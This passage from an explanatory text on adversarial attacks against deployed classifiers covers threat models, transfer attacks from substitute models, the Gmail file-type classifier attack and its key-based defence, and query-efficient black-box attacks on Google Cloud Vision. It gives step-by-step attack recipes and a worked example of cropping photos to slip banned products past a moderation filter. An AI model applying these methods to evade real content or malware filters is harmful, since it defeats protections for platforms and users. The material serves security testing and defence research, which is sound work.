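| Queries an outsider can send | Share of respondents | Published attacks needing this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | none |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | none |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | none |
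| No answer | 19.1% | none |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume a moderate number of queries, while most systems that accept queries allow either very few or an unlimited number. They are right about the limits but understate the attacks' relevance, because an attack that needs 500 queries also works wherever the limit is higher. The three rows above 1,000 add up to 24.1%, so most of the published attacks would fit within the limits of about a quarter of the systems.

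The respondents were volunteers recruited through social media, online communities and personal contacts, and they may have been wrong about what outsiders can access. Nearly half (48.1%) said they fine-tuned someone else's model. If an attacker can get the original model, saying they have "no access to the model" understates what they know. Gmail's testers had a similar advantage because Gmail used a published file-type classifier.

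### Altering numbers and altering things

Usually a program φ turns an object z (a file, a web page, a stream of network traffic) into a list of numbers called features, and the classifier f labels the list. An attack on the features searches for a change δ such that f(φ(z) + δ) is "harmless". A real attacker needs a new object z′ that still does what z was made to do and for which f(φ(z′)) is "harmless". Sometimes no real object has the features φ(z) + δ.

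Suppose a network monitor records three features of a connection: 10 packets, 5,000 bytes, and a mean packet size of 500 bytes. An optimiser finds that lowering the mean to 300 fools the classifier if nothing else changes. But 10 packets with a mean of 300 bytes contain 3,000 bytes, not 5,000, so no such connection exists. The attacker could reach a mean of 300 by adding eight packets of 50 bytes each, but the connection would then have 18 packets and 5,400 bytes, and the classifier may react to those changes. The extra packets must also not break the attack that the connection carries.

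In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) call gradient attacks impractical against network monitors because the monitors' features are highly correlated and constrained. Outsiders also usually can't query such monitors.

A web page's HTML is easier to modify than a malicious program, as CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021), the organisers' account of the contest above, notes. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) describes 14 ways to change a phishing page's HTML without affecting its appearance or function. Its attack chose among these and some earlier ones, and got pages past a laboratory detector with just 30 queries.

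For an uploaded photograph, the object and the features are nearly the same because the attacker chooses the pixels. With a camera, the attacker has to alter the scene. Evtimov and colleagues found that physical adversarial examples on video fooled the model in some frames but not in others.

Whether a change has to be small depends on who will see it. A malicious program only has to run. The victim of a phishing page sees the page but not its code, so the code can change a great deal as long as the page still looks right. A buyer sees the altered photograph in an advertisement but rarely the original, so a crop that removes a third of the picture is fine if the product is still recognisable. Faint coloured noise would be a much smaller change by any norm but might look more suspicious.

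Evtimov and colleagues cite a 2018 critique that found no realistic scenario in which a change must be imperceptible. There are probably exceptions, such as a picture that a reviewer will compare with an approved original. But the reports from the five travel companies show that people notice things that filters miss. Any threat model for content that people see should therefore state what they must still recognise and what would make them suspicious.

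### How strong an attacker to assume

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers assume too powerful an attacker and too restricted a defender. In a typical paper, the attacker has unlimited access to the model, and nobody monitors the queries. The defender may change the model or filter its inputs, but may not use account limits, monitoring or passwords, and the defence has to withstand future attacks as well as known ones.

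Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper about a hospital system that detects improper access to patient records. The imagined attacker is a doctor or nurse who has white-box access to the detector and hides one improper request among many innocent-looking ones. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get the model without help from the IT department, whose staff could bypass the detector anyway. The paper's weaker attacker still knew 30% of a week's records, about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. The comparison is a little unfair because doctors also see some of what their colleagues do, but that would not close so large a gap.

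One argument for imitating a strong attacker is that it gives a worst-case bound. A weaker attacker who can send only some of the strong attacker's inputs can't do more damage. elShehaby and Matrawy call their white-box threat model "intentionally generous" for this reason. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that a defence must also face attacks that nobody has developed yet. Its attacks defeated seven of nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted.

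The bound holds only under two conditions. First, A must include the inputs real attackers use. A limit of 0.1 on the change to each pixel excludes cropping, which can change a pixel from black to white, so a classifier can pass every test within the limit and still misclassify a cropped image. Second, the tester must find the worst input in A, and a failed attack may mean only that the search was poor.

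elShehaby and Matrawy's results illustrate the second problem. In about 2,200 experiments, small networks resisted gradient attacks better than deep ones. At the largest perturbation, attacks on their preferred small network succeeded less than 30% of the time, against more than 50% for deep networks that had trained on adversarial examples. But they attribute part of the resistance to a component whose slope is often exactly zero, which deprives the attack of gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients* warns about exactly this effect, so a better search might do much more damage.

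For a test of a live system, the critics have the better argument. Attackers have to deal with the system's other defences, so a test that assumes those defences away doesn't measure the system as deployed. Tests that imitate a strong attacker belong mainly in the owner's laboratory. Dropping them altogether would be a mistake, since nobody can rule out a capable attacker with a good reason to make the effort.

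### A threat model for an image-moderation filter

Suppose an online marketplace bans vaping devices and enforces the ban with an image classifier followed by human moderators. The marketplace has agreed to a test and will cancel any orders that buyers place. The entries below are made up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A small seller with a box of vaping devices |
| Goal | The listing stays public for 48 hours, and buyers can tell what it offers |
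| Does not count | The filter accepts the photograph, but a moderator removes the listing within 48 hours |
| Knowledge | The published rules and the seller's own past removals; nothing about the model |
| Access | Uploads through an ordinary account; sees "published" or "removed", sometimes hours later; no scores |
| Budget | One evening, a phone with a photo editor, two accounts, ten uploads per product |
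| Tolerance of being caught | Can lose one account, but not the bank account that receives the payments |
| Must survive | Buyers recognise the device, and the picture doesn't look tampered with |

The tester starts with 40 unaltered photographs, and the filter blocks 36. She crops the mouthpiece and brand name out of each of the 36, which takes about a minute per picture, and uploads them again. The filter accepts 12. After 48 hours, nine are still public, and people who haven't seen the originals recognise the device in seven of these. The filter therefore fails on 12 of the 36 cropped photographs (33%), but the attacker succeeds with 7 (19%).

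Next she tries other edits a seller might think of, such as blurring the logo, covering part of the device with a hand, or photographing the picture on a screen. If these all fail, she can prepare altered images on a substitute model. This uses few of the seller's ten uploads, but the seller would probably need to buy a tool to do it. An attack that needs 500 uploads for one photograph is outside this threat model, though the marketplace can run it on its own copy of the classifier.

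## Attacks prepared on a substitute model

The seller in the last example can risk only ten uploads per product, too few to search for an adversarial example on the marketplace's own filter. The seller could instead search on a substitute model and upload only the finished picture. They would have white-box access to the substitute and could query it as often as they like without risking a ban. The plan works only if the picture transfers, meaning that it also fools the marketplace's filter.

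Researchers usually measure transfer by taking the inputs that the target classified correctly and calculating the share that it misclassifies after the change. Published rates range from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent, mostly because some substitutes resemble their targets much more than others.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Suppose a tester wants to attack the toy spam filter without seeing its weights, and trains three filters on other collections of mail. All three give each of the eight suspicious words a weight of 0.5, as the target does, but their weights for the harmless words differ.

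| Added word | Target | Filter A | Filter B | Filter C | Average of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "agenda" | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| "minutes" | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| "weather" | 0 | −0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.2 |

The tester must lower the sum from 4.0 to below 3 by adding two words. On filter A the best pair is "weather" and "minutes", which lowers A's sum to 2.7. The target gives "weather" no weight, so its sum falls only to 3.4 and it blocks the message. On B or C the best pair is "agenda" and "minutes", and that message gets past the target with a sum of 2.8. Those two words are common in office mail everywhere, so most filters will learn negative weights for them. A's weight for "weather" is an accident of its training data, so an attack that relies on it works only on A.

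In a linear filter like this one, an attack transfers when it lines up with the target's weights. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) cites earlier research for the same idea in neural networks, where transfer was also linked to the models' complexity. Neural networks are harder to compare because two of them can do the same job but work very differently internally.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that a change to the input harms models trained on similar data in similar ways, because the models learn similar maps from inputs to outputs even if their internal workings differ. They prove this for an extreme case, in which two models compute exactly the same function. The first model is f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H internal numbers and w is a list of weights. The second applies the same rotation to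 both φ(x) and w, which leaves the function unchanged, so any change to the input does equal harm to both models. But if the rotation is random, the best attack that changes the first model's internal numbers has on average only about √(2/(πH)) of its effect when applied to the second, which is 3.5% when H is 512.

They also trained ten copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Images with altered pixels fooled the copies that hadn't been attacked about as often as the copies that had, or slightly less often. Alterations to the internal layers mostly failed on other copies.

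The proof is less helpful than it looks, because it assumes two models that give the same output for every possible input. Real models match mainly on ordinary inputs, and adversarial examples aren't ordinary. An attacker needs the two models to respond alike when the input moves in the particular directions the attack uses.

A rough calculation shows how much agreement an attack needs. Let g be the target's gradient and h the substitute's. A common attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of h, which raises the target's error by about

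ε × (g₁·sgn(h₁) + g₂·sgn(h₂) + … + gₙ·sgn(hₙ)).

A pixel helps the attack if the substitute's gradient has the same sign there as the target's, and hurts it otherwise. If all pixels matter equally and the signs agree on 60% of them, the attack has 60% − 40% = 20% of the effect it would have with the target's own gradient. That can be enough to fool the target, but it usually takes a larger perturbation.

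Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tested whether the gradients of substitute and target classifiers of handwritten digits agreed in sign. A chi-square test, which measures how far two sets of results depart from independence, gave scores between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes and the target, against 596 for random signs. The signs agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digit is. These results are strong evidence that the gradients are related, but the score is a poor guide to how well an attack will transfer. The substitute with the lowest score had the highest transfer rate (76%), while the one with the highest score had a rate of 61%.

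Transfer may also depend on which parts of a picture the models use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial examples transfer better from substitutes that have had adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Maps of which pixels influenced each model suggested that the adversarially trained models relied on the meaningful parts of the picture, which other models use too, so an attack on those parts carries over. Such maps are open to interpretation, so the explanation is less certain than the transfer result. If that result holds up, a company that publishes an adversarially trained model also gives attackers a better substitute.

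### How closely the substitute has to match

For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of faked faces, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (the general training a model gets before it learns its task) and five sets of training images. They used each detector to alter 2,000 faked images, by at most 8/255 per pixel, and tested the altered images on the other 59.

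Most attacks failed to transfer to the target. The average transfer rate was 7.21% for AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, and 19.52% for a method that looks for changes that still work after small random rotations, shifts and noise. Using a substitute with the target's exact architecture added 22 percentage points to AutoAttack's rate. For the other method, using the same pretraining (21 points) and the same training images (19 points) made the largest difference. All 60 detectors had learned the same task, so a shared task alone is clearly not enough for attacks to transfer reliably.

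Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, reached a similar view with older models. They had tried to attack large companies' services but didn't know how to train a substitute. They then built 72 image classifiers for three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, and varied the source of the images, the balance between the two classes and the architecture. Attacks transferred less well when the substitute differed from the target in any of these ways, and a different architecture reduced transfer the most.

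Two of their other findings matter for security classifiers. When one class made up only 20% of the training data, attackers could easily disguise its members as the majority class, while the reverse was very hard. Malware is often the rare class, so this imbalance favours attackers. Simple edits such as blurring or adding a black square beat the optimised attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, mostly where the substitute and target had different architectures. A tester with a poor substitute may therefore do better with simple edits.

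Many practitioners fine-tune someone else's model, so an attacker who knows nothing about the target can still guess by luck which model it was built on. A substitute built on that model has the same architecture and pretraining as the target.

### Training a substitute on the target's answers

An attacker without suitable training data can get labels from the target. The best-known recipe dates from 2016, when Papernot and colleagues used it against MetaMind, a company that trained neural networks for customers and answered queries with labels alone. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits and let the service train a classifier, whose design they never saw. It was right 94.97% of the time. The attack then took these steps:

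1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind. One set had 150 digit images that MetaMind hadn't trained on, and another had 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Send the inputs to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on these labelled inputs.
5. Use the substitute's gradients to make a new input from each existing one, doubling the set.
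6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, sending only the new inputs. They did this for six rounds.
7. Make adversarial examples on the finished substitute and send them to the target.

Step 5 is the original part. If Sₖ is the set of inputs after k rounds, the next set is

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ { x + λ·sgn(J(x)[T(x)]) : x ∈ Sₖ }.

Here T(x) is the label the target gave to x. J(x)[T(x)] lists how fast the substitute's score for that label changes as each pixel changes, and sgn keeps only the plus or minus sign of each rate. The step size λ was 0.1, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.2, 0.7), and the target labels it "3". If the substitute's score for "3" rises with the first pixel and falls with the second, the new input is (0.3, 0.6). The tester sends it to the target to see whether the label is still "3".

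These steps place queries where the substitute's output changes fastest, which is where the target's answers are most useful for training it. Papernot and colleagues also tried images with random noise, and the substitute failed to learn from them, probably because noise doesn't resemble real digits.

For step 7 they used the fast gradient sign method, which adds ε·sgn(∇c) to the image, where ∇c is the gradient of the substitute's error. With ε = 0.3, MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the altered images. They repeated the attack on models they had trained with Amazon's and Google's services.

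| Target | Substitute and starting set | Queries | Altered images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | Neural network, 150 test images | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind | Neural network, 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression, 100 test images | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | Logistic regression, 100 test images | 800 | 88.94% |

The number of queries is the size of the starting set, doubled once for each round. The paper gives only 6,400 for MetaMind, which fits the hand-drawn set, so the 9,600 comes from applying the same formula to 150 images. Because doubling soon requires a large number of queries, Papernot and colleagues also tried extending only a random sample of 400 inputs per round after the third. Ten rounds then took 3,600 queries instead of 102,400, with some loss of accuracy.

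The substitutes were poor classifiers. The one behind the 84.24% result classified only 81.20% of ordinary digits correctly, and the one trained on hand-drawn digits only 67.00%. Evidently, a substitute doesn't have to be good at the task to be useful for an attack. The paper reports that the choice of architecture had limited impact, but its numbers are less clear. In a laboratory test against a digit classifier with ε = 0.4, a substitute with the target's architecture achieved 76%, while eight other designs achieved between 43% and 66%.

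These results are historical and make the attack look easier than it would be today. A change of 0.3 per pixel is almost ten times the limit in the deepfake study. It leaves a black-and-white digit readable but would be obvious in a photograph. The percentages also include digits that the target would have misclassified without the attack. The services were live, but the researchers had created the target models themselves for a simple task, with no other filters to evade.

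The method remains useful to testers because it exposes defences that only hide the gradient. Papernot and colleagues trained their own digit classifier on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15, then attacked it with ε = 0.3. A white-box attack succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 39% for one prepared on a substitute. An attacker with full knowledge should never do worse than one without it, so the white-box attack must have missed adversarial examples that existed. When the researchers trained the classifier with ε = 0.3 instead, the substitute attack succeeded only 1.3% of the time.

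### Why several substitutes work better than one

In the toy example, filter A's weight for "weather" was misleading. If the tester averages the three filters, that weight shrinks to −0.2, while "agenda" and "minutes" stay at −0.6. Those two words are then the best pair, and they beat the target.

Suppose each substitute's gradient is c + eᵢ, where c is shared by all models of this kind and eᵢ is specific to that model. The average over n substitutes is c + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. If the eᵢ are independent, the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so with 16 substitutes it is a quarter as large as with one. An attack on the average therefore has to rely mainly on c, which the target probably shares. Substitutes with the same architecture are likely to have some errors in common, which averaging doesn't remove, so it helps to use different architectures as well as more substitutes. *Teach Me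 to Trick* (2025) describes a more elaborate version from 2019, in which Qin and colleagues trained a substitute so that attacks on it would work across a range of models.

The evidence is mixed. In the experiment with ten copies of one classifier, Gupta and colleagues attacked one, three, five or seven copies at once and saw no clear gain from using more. This is probably because the copies were so alike that an attack on one already worked nearly as well on the others.

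The deepfake study suggests how much an attacker could gain by using several substitutes. Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if any version of it fooled the target, whichever substitute and method produced it. They excluded substitutes that had the target's architecture or all of its training images. The success rate was 64.48%, compared with single-substitute averages of 7% and 20%.

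This is an upper limit for an attacker with those substitutes, because the researchers picked the version that worked after seeing the results. Their rules allowed 30 or 40 substitutes for each target, so each image had 60 or 80 versions. An attacker who couldn't tell which version would work might have to send most of them, and the system might flag every failure. For the seller with ten uploads, it makes more sense to average the substitutes and send one picture.

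### A method that claims a guarantee

None of these attacks guarantees success. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, claim that theirs does, given some assumptions about the substitute. It concentrates on one image at a time and works as follows:

1. Choose an image x that the target classifies correctly and a radius R, the most that any pixel may change.
2. Label the image and the 299 most similar ones from a random sample of 10,000 by querying the target, and train a small substitute on the answers.
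3. Find an adversarial example z for the substitute within the radius, and send it to the target.
4. If the target makes the same mistake, stop.
5. Otherwise add z and the target's answer to the training set and retrain the substitute. Then search again, but only in a smaller region around z. Its radius is 0.99 times the distance between the last two attempts.

The proof relies on this shrinking. After enough rounds, two successive attempts are so close together that the substitute must give both the same label. That label is wrong for the newer attempt, because the attack on the substitute succeeded, so it is wrong for the older one too. But the older attempt is now in the training set, where the substitute has learned to match the target's labels. The target must therefore have given the older attempt the same wrong label, which means the attacker already had an adversarial example.

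The method has to succeed by round k, where k is the smallest whole number for which

0.99ᵏ × R ≤ m/G.

G is the fastest rate at which the substitute's scores can change. Half the gap between its top two scores must exceed the margin m on every training example. The paper gives no values for G or m, but with R = 0.125 and made-up values of G = 10 and m = 0.05, k is 321. Its tests on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, allowed 500 queries, 300 of which were used for the first training set. The guarantee may therefore not apply until well after the queries have run out.

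The assumptions have a more basic problem. The proof requires that, in every round, the substitute matches the target on every training example by a clear margin and the attack on the substitute succeeds, however small the region has become. If the target has no adversarial examples within the radius, these assumptions can't both hold in every round, because together they imply that such an example exists. The guarantee is therefore that the target has a weakness nearby if the tester can keep fooling an accurate substitute, not that every classifier can be fooled. Chistyakova and Pautov say that testers can check the assumptions in practice, and they list reducing the reliance on them as future work.

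In the paper's experiments, the method fooled two laboratory image models on all 100 ImageNet photographs, with about 488 queries each. Several label-only methods, which search on the target directly, also fooled the models on every photograph but needed larger changes. When the target returned only labels, the average largest pixel change was 0.153 for one model and 0.165 for the other, both above the stated radius of 0.125. The paper doesn't explain this, and at least some of the examples must lie outside the region that the proof covers. The method is a promising way to save queries, but the results don't yet prove that a particular deployed system is vulnerable.

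### The Gmail study: the attack

The fullest public account of a substitute attack on a deployed system is the 2025 study of Gmail's malware detection. The attack targeted Magika, the neural network that identifies file types for Gmail. Gmail had added Magika because it was more accurate than older tools on many important file types, although its developers had warned that they hadn't designed it to resist attack.

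Nasr and colleagues sent samples through Gmail and found that the deployed classifier behaved much like the published version. The two turned out to have identical parameters, so the "substitute" was an exact copy of the target and the attack on that component was white-box.

Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika, a file-type classifier that reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, whatever the file's size. They adapted their search from a method for attacking language models. It uses the gradient to shortlist the bytes that most affect the answer, tries a batch of changes, keeps the best one and repeats. They first tested 1,130 files, ten of each of Magika's 113 types, without requiring the altered files to still work. Changing five bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases.

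A broken file is useless to an attacker, so they then allowed only changes that kept the file valid and working. They tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. In every format, they reached the 90% success rate mentioned earlier by changing at most 13 bytes, and they reached 100% with more changes. Office files needed the most changes. Thirteen bytes is 0.8% of what Magika reads, a normal size for an adversarial perturbation, though it is a tiny fraction of a file of several megabytes.

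### The Gmail study: the defences

The obvious remedy was to stop using the published parameters, which would force attackers to rely on transfer. The researchers tested how much this would help against an attacker who knows the design and training method, can collect similar data, and can train many substitutes.

Retraining the same design with a new random seed gave some protection against attacks prepared on a single substitute. Attacks that changed ten bytes succeeded 90% of the time against the known model, but 35% of the time when the researchers prepared them on one substitute and tried them on a retrained model. Adding a second substitute noticeably improved the attack, and using many made it nearly as successful as attacking the known model directly. A new seed changes a model's quirks but not the part of its gradient that it shares with other models of the same design, which attackers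 can find by combining several substitutes.

Several other ways of making the private model different had the same weakness:

- A different architecture lowered transfer, but a varied set of substitutes recovered some of the loss.
- Reading a secret selection of bytes lowered it a lot. With up to 4,096 substitutes that guessed at the selection, the attack still passed 90%. An attacker could also narrow down the selection by sending probe files.
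- Training the public model so that its gradients pointed away from the private model's worked against one substitute. Attackers who trained more substitutes in the same way overcame it.

Adversarial training failed for another reason. The researchers trained a private model on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 altered bytes. It resisted attacks up to roughly the size it had trained on, but larger attacks almost always succeeded. Its accuracy on ordinary files also fell, from 99% to 97% with 10 bytes and to below 90% with 15. This is probably because a few bytes often carry the best evidence of a file's type, and a model that must give the same answer whichever 15 bytes an attacker changes can't rely heavily on any of them. A drop from 99% to 97% means 20 million more mistakes per billion files, which is a lot for a defence that an attacker can beat by changing a few more bytes.

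The defence Google adopted scrambles the input with a secret key before it reaches the network. It uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that scrambles data in repeated rounds. The system cuts the input's 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and applies a single round to each. The network is trained on scrambled bytes from the start, so it works without the originals.

The defended model is f(Eₖ(x)), where Eₖ scrambles the input x with key k. An attacker without the key has to train substitutes of the form f′(Eⱼ(x)), with some other key j. A change of a few bytes that moves Eⱼ(x) in a harmful direction moves Eₖ(x) in an unrelated one, so the attack becomes much less effective. Training more substitutes helps less than before, because there are vastly more possible keys than sensible ways to choose which bytes to read.

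Using the whole cipher would protect the model better but ruin it as a classifier, since the slightest difference between two files would make their scrambled versions look unrelated. With one round of the cipher, enough of the pattern survives for the network to learn from. Scrambling each block separately also helps, because the same 16 bytes always produce the same result. A version that linked each block to the previous one was much less accurate. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

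The researchers then attacked the defended model using 512 substitute models, each with its own key and seed. Attacks that changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Even this figure may overstate how well the attacks transfer, because many random changes to a file can also cause a model to misclassify it.

The improvement from 90% at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 can't all be credited to the scrambling, because the attacker had the exact model in the first case but not in the second. A fairer comparison is with the model that had only a new seed, where a large enough ensemble nearly matched the direct attack. An ensemble of 512 achieved little against the scrambled model, so the key clearly made a difference of its own.

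### What the Gmail results leave open

The end-to-end attack worked only on an attachment with its file extension removed or changed. When a PDF kept its extension, Gmail appeared to send it to the PDF scanner without relying on Magika. A file without an extension won't open automatically on some victims' computers, and some victims will be suspicious of it. The attack also assumes the malware is new enough for the signature check to miss it. The 13-byte result therefore measures the weakness of one component, and the risk to Gmail's users was probably much smaller.

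Nasr and colleagues confirmed that the malware still worked for the files in their proof of concept, but not for every format. The defence code is public, but they withheld their attack code, so outsiders can't easily check the numbers.

It is also unclear whether the defence would work for other tasks. The researchers suspect that it suits this one because file types differ so much that their patterns survive some scrambling. Photographs of a vaping device and a pen differ in subtler ways, and scrambling the pixels might destroy the evidence a moderation filter needs.

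The key protects only against attacks prepared on other models. Anyone with both the key and the parameters could attack the defended model directly. An attacker with neither could still send altered files to the live system and learn from its responses. In the researchers' tests, direct attacks on the target worked better than transferred ones.

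## Attacks that learn from the system's answers

A tester who has no good substitute model can query the target itself, using each answer to choose the next query. This can succeed when attacks transferred from a substitute fail. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) attacked eight classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. On one of them, three attacks that queried the target cut accuracy to about 50% while changing each pixel by at most 16/255. An attack prepared on a substitute under the same limit left accuracy at 100%. These figures are for digital images, and the results changed considerably when the researchers printed and scanned the ballots.

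As with the toy spam filter, the search is much easier when the system returns scores than when it returns only labels.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

If the system returns scores, a tester can estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker would calculate. The obvious way is to query the system with one pixel value raised by a small amount σ, query again with it lowered by σ, and divide the difference between the two scores by 2σ. The tester repeats this for every value in the image. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so a single gradient takes 536,406 queries. The gradient changes as the image changes, so the tester has to estimate it again after every step of the attack. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, quote a price of at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one commercial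 image filter. At that price, one gradient would cost nearly $1,300.

Their alternative is to change every pixel at once, in a random direction. Let f(x) be the score that the tester wants to raise, and let u be a list of random numbers, one for each pixel value, with mean 0 and variance 1. For a small σ,

f(x + σu) − f(x − σu) ≈ 2σ(∇f·u),

where ∇f is the gradient and ∇f·u is the slope of the score in the direction u. Two queries therefore measure one slope. To turn the slope back into a direction, the tester multiplies it by u. Entry i of the result is

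(∇f·u)uᵢ = ∇fᵢuᵢ² + (terms that contain uᵢuⱼ for other pixels j).

On average uᵢ² is 1 and uᵢuⱼ is 0, so only ∇fᵢ is left. Averaging over n random directions gives the estimator

g = (1/2nσ) Σ [f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)]u.

Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and the score is f = 0.6 + 0.3a − 0.1b. The true gradient, which the tester doesn't know, is (0.3, −0.1). The tester starts at a = b = 0.5 with σ = 0.1 and tries two directions.

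| Direction u | f(x + σu) | f(x − σu) | Difference times u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.72 | 0.68 | (0.04, 0.04) |
| (1, −1) | 0.74 | 0.66 | (0.08, −0.08) |

The last column adds up to (0.12, −0.04). Dividing by 2nσ = 0.4 gives (0.3, −0.1), which is exactly right because this score is linear and the two directions are perpendicular. The method saves no queries here, since measuring the two pixels separately would also take four.

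The method saves queries on large images, where the tester uses far fewer directions than there are pixels and accepts a poor estimate of the gradient. The 2018 paper used 50 directions, or 100 queries, for each estimate. For an image with 268,203 values, the cosine between such an estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(50/268,203), or 0.014, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. The attack still works because the tester can take hundreds of steps. Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of the estimate's sign, then pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond the permitted distance from the original.

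In an earlier version of the work, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (2017), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues tried this on a laboratory copy of Inception-v3. For each of 1,000 photographs, they chose a wrong class at random and allowed a change of up to 0.05 per pixel. The attack produced the chosen class for 99.2% of the photographs, with an average of 24,780 queries. That is less than 5% of the queries needed to estimate a single gradient pixel by pixel.

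Ilyas and colleagues claimed that their attack used 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier methods. The improvement is probably large, but the number is uncertain. The main earlier method adjusted pixels a few at a time, so it never estimated a full gradient. Ilyas and colleagues did not compare the two methods directly because the earlier one measured perturbation size differently. Their own attack needed many more queries to make images that kept fooling the classifier when rotated by up to 30 degrees, with an average of 3.78 million per image across ten images.

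A tester who can see scores can attack without estimating a gradient. In Square Attack, one of the methods that Acharya and colleagues used, the tester changes the pixels in a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change only if it reduces the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class. The squares start large and shrink as the attack goes on.

### The attacks on Google Cloud Vision

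Ilyas and colleagues also attacked a live service, Google Cloud Vision, which returned much less information than their laboratory model. It listed a varying number of labels for each image, up to ten, with "confidence scores" that did not add up to one. Google had not published the full set of labels.

One attack started from a photograph of a rifle and searched for changes that lowered the highest score Google gave to any label similar to "gun". With changes limited to 0.1 per pixel, the attack removed the original label from Google's list.

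They then set out to make Google label a photograph of two skiers as "dog". This was harder, because "dog" was not in the list for that photograph and so had no score to raise. They solved the problem by starting from the other end:

1. Start with a photograph of a dog, which the service labels "dog".
2. Move every pixel towards its value in the skiing photograph, as far as possible without losing "dog" from the list.
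3. Estimate the gradient of the "dog" score and change the image to raise that score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every pixel is within 0.1 of the skiing photograph.

The final picture looked like the skiers, but Google labelled it "dog". In the laboratory, with a limit of 0.05 and access to only the top label and its score, the same method reached the chosen class for 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. For Google, Ilyas and colleagues showed one image of each kind and gave no count of queries. The experiment proved that the attack was possible on a live service, but it didn't measure how often the attack would work.

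Two years later, *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (Juuti, Atli and Asokan, 2019) reported the same result with about 500 queries instead of about 20,000. Its method, PRISM, also starts with a picture of the chosen class and moves towards the original. But it uses about ten publicly available image models as substitutes to compute gradients without querying the target, and queries the target only to check whether the picture still has the chosen label. The paper estimated that one adversarial example cost $0.60 at Google's prices at the time, compared with $26 for the earlier attack.

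The comparison is rough because Juuti and colleagues estimated the 20,000 themselves, from about 170 gradient steps, and both figures come from one photograph. They also aimed for the label "Canidae", the dog family, while the earlier attack aimed for "dog". Google had retrained its classifier in the meantime, and by March 2019 the original adversarial image no longer worked. The service seems to have kept changing, because in January 2019 about 400 queries were enough with a limit of 0.05, while in May it took about 500 with a limit of 0.1.

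Their laboratory results are better evidence. They tried to make Inception-v3 assign a chosen wrong class to each of 100 images, with a limit of 1,000 queries. PRISM succeeded on 69%, with a median of 11 queries, and a version that used a random selection of the substitutes each time succeeded on 75%. The random-direction estimator succeeded on none, but it reached 88% when the limit was raised to 100,000 queries, using an average of 44,158. Substitutes save many queries on the images where they work, and direct estimation can handle most of the others.

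Juuti and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the methods that need the fewest queries. The tester first sends one picture prepared entirely on substitute models, then uses PRISM up to 50 queries, the randomised version up to 1,000, and the estimator after that. On four laboratory models, this sequence succeeded on 94% to 100% of images and averaged between 1,419 and 13,477 queries. The estimator alone succeeded on 88% to 94% of images and needed between 28,875 and 44,158 queries.

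Testers should expect to save fewer queries in practice. Juuti and colleagues used the same 100 images to decide when to switch methods and to measure the results. Their substitute models were also trained on the same public collection of photographs as the laboratory targets. Against Google's classifier, which is trained on private data, PRISM needed hundreds of queries rather than about ten.

### Measuring distance with labels alone

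If the system returns only labels, the estimator usually fails because both of its queries return the same label, so the difference is zero. To solve this, Ilyas and colleagues made 50 noisy copies of each image and used the share that the classifier labelled "dog" as a score. This worked, but it multiplied the number of queries by 50, and a typical image took millions of queries.

A cheaper approach is to measure how far away the decision boundary is. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, define the distance along a direction v as

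g(v) = min{ r > 0 : F(x + r·v) ≠ y },

where F gives the classifier's label for an image and y is the correct label of the original image x. In words, g(v) is the shortest distance along v at which the label changes. The tester's task is to find the direction for which this distance is smallest.

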